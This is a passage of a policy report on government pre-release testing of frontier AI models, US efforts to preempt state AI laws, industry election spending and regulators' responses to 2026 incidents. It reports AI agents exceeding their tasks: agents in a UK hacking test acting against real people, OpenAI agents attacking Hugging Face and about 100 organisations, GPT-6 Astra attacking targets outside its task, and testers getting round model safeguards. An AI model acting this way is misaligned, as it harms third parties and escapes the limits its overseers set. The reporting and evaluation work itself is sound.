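In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the US institute. Such memoranda normally record what the parties intend without binding them legally. The institute would receive major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The British institute had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, as Anthropic's Jack Clark noted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

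Anthropic then gave both institutes a pre-release version for a limited period. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that staff first ran their tests on practice tasks and checked the results by hand for test faults that might have lowered the model's performance. They corrected those faults before running the full set, which matters because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

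Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out in an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the next message. This continued until the model solved the task or reached the step limit.

The institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested the strength of its safeguards. Claude solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Claude did much worse than human experts on most biology questions, but with specialist software it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

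The o1 test was less smooth. The version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the safety measures planned for release and had trouble using tools, according to the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Staff adapted their software, found remaining faults after the full run, and ran everything again. The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the same 40 hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On that measure o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. Because there were so few challenges, the score is imprecise:

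standard error ≈ √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.08

A different set of 40 challenges could therefore easily have moved o1's score by eight percentage points. The test could detect a large jump in ability but was too coarse to rank similar models.

The companies saw the initial findings before releasing their models. Specialists from two federal agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), also read transcripts of the hacking tests on o1 and gave their opinion of its abilities. The institutes did not publish their report on Claude until 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the British institute did not publish its biology findings.

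The companies alone decided whether to release their models. Both institutes could usually get past the version of Claude's safeguards they tested, and Anthropic released the model anyway. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the campaign group Center for AI Policy, found the results alarming. They would be more alarming for a more capable model, since weak safeguards do less harm when the model can give little dangerous help. The institutes warned that their results did not indicate whether either model was safe or appropriate to release.

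### What limited the testers' access

Outsiders complained in 2024 that the institutes had too little access to models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the June version of that model, suggested that Anthropic had given the British institute only limited access. It pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. This makes a large difference to the result, because a tester who meets a refusal learns that the safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed it.

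The joint reports also acknowledged that the institutes had little time. Users would have months to discover techniques that testers missed. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a person would have been paid to do it. Limited time and limited spending both tend to make a model look less capable than it is.

Access had improved by 2026. In May of that year, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, having already renegotiated its two earlier ones. Developers now often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its British counterpart had tested over 30 models by October 2025, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial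 Intelligence* (2025).

### Whether governments can measure dangerous abilities in time

The British institute's hacking tests provide the best public evidence. They include short puzzles, graded by the skill a person would need, and long simulations of an attack on a company's network:

| Model | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Late 2024 | Solved 36% of apprentice-level puzzles |
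| o1 | Late 2024 | Solved 46% of apprentice-level puzzles |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Solved 73% of expert-level puzzles; completed one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | Second model to complete a full simulation |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Completed the same simulation as its predecessor in 6 of 10 attempts, and a harder one in 3 of 10 |

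Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted who could use it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it was the first model to take over the institute's simulated network, in a 32-step attack. A human professional would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and the next best model completed 16, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result mainly shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations.

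*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes how the institute tested a newer version about a month later. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the rise from three successes to six reflects an improvement in the model. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would score three or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six or more about as often. The newer version's success on the harder simulation is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

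The institute also learned from these tests that its forecasts were too low. In November 2025 it estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Ability would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. A government that planned its defences around the first estimate would have been underprepared, so it was useful to revise it within three months.

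GPT-6 Astra shows what an independent test can add to a company's own. OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks and recorded 34 serious problems with Astra, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI ran a narrower test, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, to see whether the model would attack simulated targets outside its task by tampering with software that others rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

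Both findings may be correct, since Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary office work but worse when given a hacking task. Socket, a software security company, likewise cautions in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's results do not show that Astra will respect limits in every setting. Without the British test, the public would have seen only the average result, which was reassuring.

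Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The model was Anthropic's Mythos 5, and staff stopped the exercise after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A testing body that must stop for weeks to repair its own security will be slower to notice what new models can do, though the institute caught this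 failure far sooner than OpenAI caught the one in July.

Governments can now measure a new hacking ability within weeks, provided that a company hands over the model. In December 2025 the British government said it wanted to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", and for hacking it largely does. Government testing of biological risks is harder to judge, because governments have good reasons to keep the results secret. Testing also remains tied mainly to release. The 2024 agreements covered major new models around the time they became public, so they may leave out internal prototypes.

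### Whether a bad result can stop or change a release

No public case shows that either institute's findings stopped a release. Testing can still lead a company to fix a model, and the clearest documented example is GPT-5.5. DigitalToday reports that British testers took about six hours to find a way around its safeguards that worked on every malicious request they had prepared. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from completing its final check, so nobody outside the company confirmed that the patch worked.

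That case is encouraging about what testers can find, but less so about what happens afterwards. The institute could only report that its check was unfinished, while a regulator could have required OpenAI to wait until it was complete. The institute's work may still have lasting benefits, because OpenAI says it tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. If those include the ones British testers found, reporting a flaw once can make every later model a little safer.

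The public learned of the worst finding about Astra after its release. OpenAI began offering the model on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and AISI published its results on 28 September. The delay is less troubling because the institute had switched off filters that protect the public version. But customers who had given Astra access to their systems in the meantime might have wanted to know about the finding sooner.

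Governments can also restrict access to a model by other means, such as export law. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the United States temporarily limited exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, which in effect barred foreign users. Ticong adds in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review.

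The optimists also predicted that testing would lead governments to write or change rules. In May 2026, the White House was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release, and officials cited Mythos as the reason. The executive order that followed in June made participation voluntary. It set up a classified assessment of models' hacking ability, and developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. In August the White House said it had completed the testing framework, but it did not publish the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

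Mythos evidently changed policy, but it is unclear how much of the change came from the institutes' measurements and how much from Anthropic's own warnings. The new arrangement makes testing harder to check. The director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because the standard is classified, few people with the expertise to spot errors in it will see it. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, check the assessments.

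### The price of voluntary access

In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, though American organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for compulsory independent testing.

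The Next Web reasonably replied at the time that AISI had tested Astra only days earlier, so one missing model might be a single decision rather than a policy. Later that month, however, reports emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, which meant the British institute depended on the American government as well as on the companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

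A British law requiring testing might not have helped. The institute said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Britain can make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but that gives it little leverage over a company that is not offering the model there. Compulsory testing would work better in the United States, where the developers are, or in a market as large as the EU.

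The best argument for voluntary testing is that it started quickly. Britain had an institute 11 months after ChatGPT appeared, and by June 2024 it had tested a leading model before the model's release. The European Commission could not compel a developer to provide access until August 2026, more than two years later. Voluntary testers also learned what to ask for, such as models with reduced safeguards, before any legislature had to write those requirements into law. And companies may be more forthcoming with a body that cannot punish them.

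But the need for speed in 2023 does not explain why the institute was still receiving models to test under voluntary agreements in October 2026. When an MP asked about compulsory testing in July 2025, a minister replied that the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament.

Dependence on companies could also make testers timid, since a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next request. AISI's published findings show little sign of this. Those on GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Astra were all unflattering to companies whose models it needs. Mythos 5.1 appeared only weeks after the report on Mythos 5, but no public evidence connects the two, and the White House's request is another possible explanation. Anthropic has not given its reasons and is not required to.

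It is harder for outsiders to see which models the institute never received. When asked in January 2026 about access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, a minister said that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a date, and was then given one when its members were away. If AISI published a list of the models it had asked for and not received, refusals would at least do some damage to companies' reputations, and this would need no new law.

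Political decisions within government can also weaken a testing body. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up shares in Anthropic to become director of CAISI in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that he lost the job after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. Governments need technical experts, but most people who know frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them. A government might reasonably ask such people to give up their shares, as Burns did, but if it still rejects them after that, it will struggle to find anyone qualified.

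Britain had regained at least some access by October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident this would continue but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

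## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

By the end of 2026, the only American statutes written for frontier developers were state laws. By then, the federal government had spent well over a year trying to override state AI laws of every kind. Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given it. The president has much less power to do so, because an executive order only instructs the executive branch. It can direct government lawyers to sue a state or require a department to attach conditions to its grants, but the state's law stays in force until a judge blocks it or the state changes it.

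Even Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and spoke favourably of the White House's proposals, said that preemption authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws through Congress, in 2025, by adding a ten-year moratorium on them to a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with no federal AI rules to replace them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

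The margin probably overstates the opposition, since senators have little reason to vote for a provision that is about to lose. Republican leaders tried again. In November President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This second attempt also failed. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen counted social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals among the opponents.

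### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme's funding that was meant for purposes other than building networks.

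The order did not itself remove any state law. The Commerce Department had 90 days to name the laws it considered onerous but missed the deadline, so states could not tell which laws would cost them money. The threat was still part of the reason Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills in 2026, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

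The White House also pressed states directly. Utah's HB 286 resembled California's SB 53, with the same compute threshold, revenue test for the heaviest duties and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Its author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back, so the letter may have delayed it by no more than a year.

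### The March framework and the FTC statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for a law preempting state AI laws. Under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not penalise developers when someone else uses their product unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their control over where data centres go, and their rules for the AI they buy, AP reported.

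The distinction between developing AI and using it would have divided the laws of Republican states as well as Democratic ones. Texas, for example, prohibits developing AI that encourages people to harm themselves. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told AP that a federal statute based on this distinction could override parts of the Texas code and leave others in force. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework immediately. It changed no law, but the main House bill that June used the same distinction.

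The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the next attempt on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a state law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is an agency's interpretation of the law, and courts can interpret the law differently. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

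### Colorado changes its law before any ruling

By the time the FTC voted, Colorado had replaced the law in question. The original act, passed in 2024, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating against people in decisions such as hiring and medical care. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department each sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on either suit, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

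The administration got much of what it wanted without having to prove that the old law was invalid. It is hard to say how much the suits contributed. Two years after passing the act, Colorado had still not let it take effect, which suggests that the state had its own doubts. Its attorney general had also threatened to sue over the executive order, so the state was not acting only out of fear of Washington. But a legislature that is already unsure about a law has less reason to keep it if the state must pay to defend it against the federal government.

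Colorado's own legislators made the change, so it was not preemption in the legal sense. For anyone who wants to learn from state experiments, though, the result is much the same, because nobody will find out whether the testing duties reduced discrimination. No federal law has replaced those duties.

Minnesota kept and defended its ban on AI services that "nudify" pictures of real people, which carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued three months after the law passed and a few days before it took effect, claiming that the ban violated freedom of speech. In September 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case went on, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. The Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that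 the ban covers conduct that federal law allows, according to The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. The ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a frontier safety law, but it suggests that a state that defends its law can keep it in force for some time.

### The FRONTIER Act

Only one proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came close to offering states something in return for overriding their laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat willing to support preemption, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities had helped persuade her.

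The draft would have frozen state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors. It would also have written the testing body CAISI into law, with $300 million over three years. The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that names some of the affected laws. The draft would preempt a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption.

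Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two software industry associations supported the draft. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze because they expected technology companies to use it in court against a wide range of state measures.

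A single bill might have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split up the draft. In July the Science Committee approved the parts sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. Trahan announced another version after the midterm elections.

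| | June draft | July bill (H.R. 9925) | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Any that specifically regulate how models are developed, for three years | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the bill |
| Developers with heavier duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, counted over three years | Full text not yet published |
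| Outside checks | Audit every six months | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers | Adds audits where AI systems help build new models |

The sponsors of the July bill intended it to reach state laws already on the books, though the word "new" in the bill might suggest otherwise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

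The July bill is stricter than California's SB 53 in several respects. It counts loss of control as a reportable incident whether or not anyone is hurt. Its penalties run to $1 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

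The bill has weak points too. Officials could raise its compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to dangerous models trained with less compute. Outside assessors would judge whether a very large developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a great deal of danger by that standard. The developer would also hire its own assessor, though from a list of licensed ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its statement *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

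### The argument for one national standard

The case for national AI rules is stronger than the moratorium made it seem. A catastrophe caused by AI would not stop at a state border, and even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. It also has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and a testing body that no state could easily reproduce. If Congress replaced three similar state laws with one that required audits and allowed officials to stop a dangerous model, people in all 50 states would be better protected, including those whose legislatures have passed no such law.

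LawAI also argues that a statute could be fairer to companies because it could limit the government as well as developers. Federal officials who want to restrict a frontier model quickly must now rely on powers that were not designed for AI and may be legally doubtful, and the company gets no due process.

Industry puts more weight on the cost of differing rules. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, said that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. CCIA has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. All but $39 billion of that is extra tax revenue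 that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions.

The complaint about conflicting rules is also weakest for the laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace. California, New York and Illinois have much the same laws, and the heavier duties fall on very large companies that can afford to comply with all three. Schruers's example concerns consumer services, where the July bill would still let states protect minors and regulate how companies use AI.

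Opponents reply that most federal attempts aimed to remove state rules before there was anything to replace them. That was true of the moratorium, the defence bill amendment and the executive order. The July bill largely avoids this problem because it includes both preemption and federal duties. But if preemption took effect at once, state duties could still lapse before their federal replacements were ready. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for assessors, and it missed its 90-day deadline under the executive order.

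A second objection is that states could not add anything later. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze. If METR's task horizons went on doubling every four months, they would grow about 500-fold in that time:

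2^(36 ÷ 4) = 2^9 = 512

Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But Congress has passed no general AI law in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, so counting on it to update a federal standard quickly would be unwise.

Trahan's November plan addresses the ceiling through what her office calls "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are "more protective" than the federal one. Courts could find that hard to judge if, for example, a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but for fewer kinds of incident. The plan would also give companies much less of the uniformity they wanted. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law.

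### Lobbying and election spending

Companies and their trade associations asked Congress for a federal standard while fighting state bills one by one. CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast, but he signed it.

Much of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, set out to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1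 million to the super PAC network.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investor Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

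The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which makes its 85% success rate less impressive. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to show that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. He attributes their retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs.

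They spent most heavily on one primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, the architect of New York's frontier safety law, was running for the House as a Democrat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June. The race is weak evidence that industry money can end the career of anyone who regulates AI, because the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, though other legislators may have drawn that lesson. The race also led Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, after protests from OpenAI's employees.

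Some of the spending seems to have achieved very little. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. It and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed far more, $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent over $445 million, but he had many political aims besides AI policy.

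These sums only partly fit the idea of capture, because AI money was on both sides and the side that wanted preemption had not obtained it by the end of the year. But an industry needs much less to stop a federal law than to pass one, because it can succeed in either chamber or with the president.

### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The new members of the House include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original act.

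A federal law that wipes out state AI rules without replacing them now has very little chance of passing, and a strong federal law is not much more likely to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump has vowed to veto bills from a Democratic Congress. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House, depending on the House races not yet called.

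Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, had argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan deal even with Republicans in charge. Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom who wants a federal standard, had also warned that delay makes one harder to achieve because states keep adding laws that differ. States are likely to add them faster now that Democrats have gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. Trump can still use lawsuits, grant conditions and letters against states that legislate, but fewer governors are now friendly to him.

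The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan may now go ahead without him, since he has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would give states most of what they asked for, but without a Republican partner she will find it harder to win the votes of the four Republican senators she needs, let alone the president's signature.

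## How regulators responded to the incidents of 2026

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 had been in force for five weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. At that level the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If so, OpenAI broke the law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

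*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's defence. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that it has no definitive test of this autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

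The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation into the complaint. California sued OpenAI nine months later, but over other events.

The dispute exposes a weakness in letting companies write their own standards. If the wording is unclear, the company also gets to interpret it unless a judge rules on the meaning. An official answer in the spring, even one that cleared OpenAI, would have shown every large developer how strictly California would interpret these documents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". In fairness to the state, the law was new and the technical question was hard. The attorney general had only recently announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according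 to Jenner & Block.

### What happened between April and July

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI later found other cases. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations whose security its models had bypassed or whose websites or services they had affected, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Its agents had also got into government websites in Australia and the United States.

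Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

### When officials acted

The table counts days from 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended.

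| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | 8 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its own incidents | 17 |
| 2 August | European Commission's enforcement powers begin | 20 |
| 24 August (probably) | Commission's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 42 |
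| Early September | California announces a formal investigation of OpenAI | 50 to 55 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry becomes public | 79 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

Published accounts date the EU's first requests to either 24 or 29 August. The 24th was a Monday and the 29th a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Either way, the office used its powers within four weeks of getting them. That is good evidence that it had prepared for enforcement, but weaker evidence that it was reacting to the attack, since it would probably have sent its first requests around then anyway. The Commission later put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. If those questions were formal requests under the Act, a misleading answer could lead to a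 fine.

Sources also differ slightly on when California served its subpoena. IBTimes UK places it in October, but *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which the California Attorney General's Office released on 1 October, gives the date as 30 September.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the whole industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes the inquiry as following the Hugging Face attack and notes that such inquiries can take years. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) placed its start before OpenAI had disclosed the attack, in which case the FTC was already concerned about something else. In July the agency had proposed a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted, even as it used its general consumer protection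 powers to examine the same companies.

Other states have mostly held back so far. Myrow reports that fifteen have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which keeps open the option of suing. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California filed, but over harm to people who use ChatGPT.

Private groups have asked the courts for much more. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of ‘catastrophic’* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. Although lawsuits are routine, a court order to stop AI development would be about as extraordinary as any measure governments have considered.

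### The laws behind California's lawsuit

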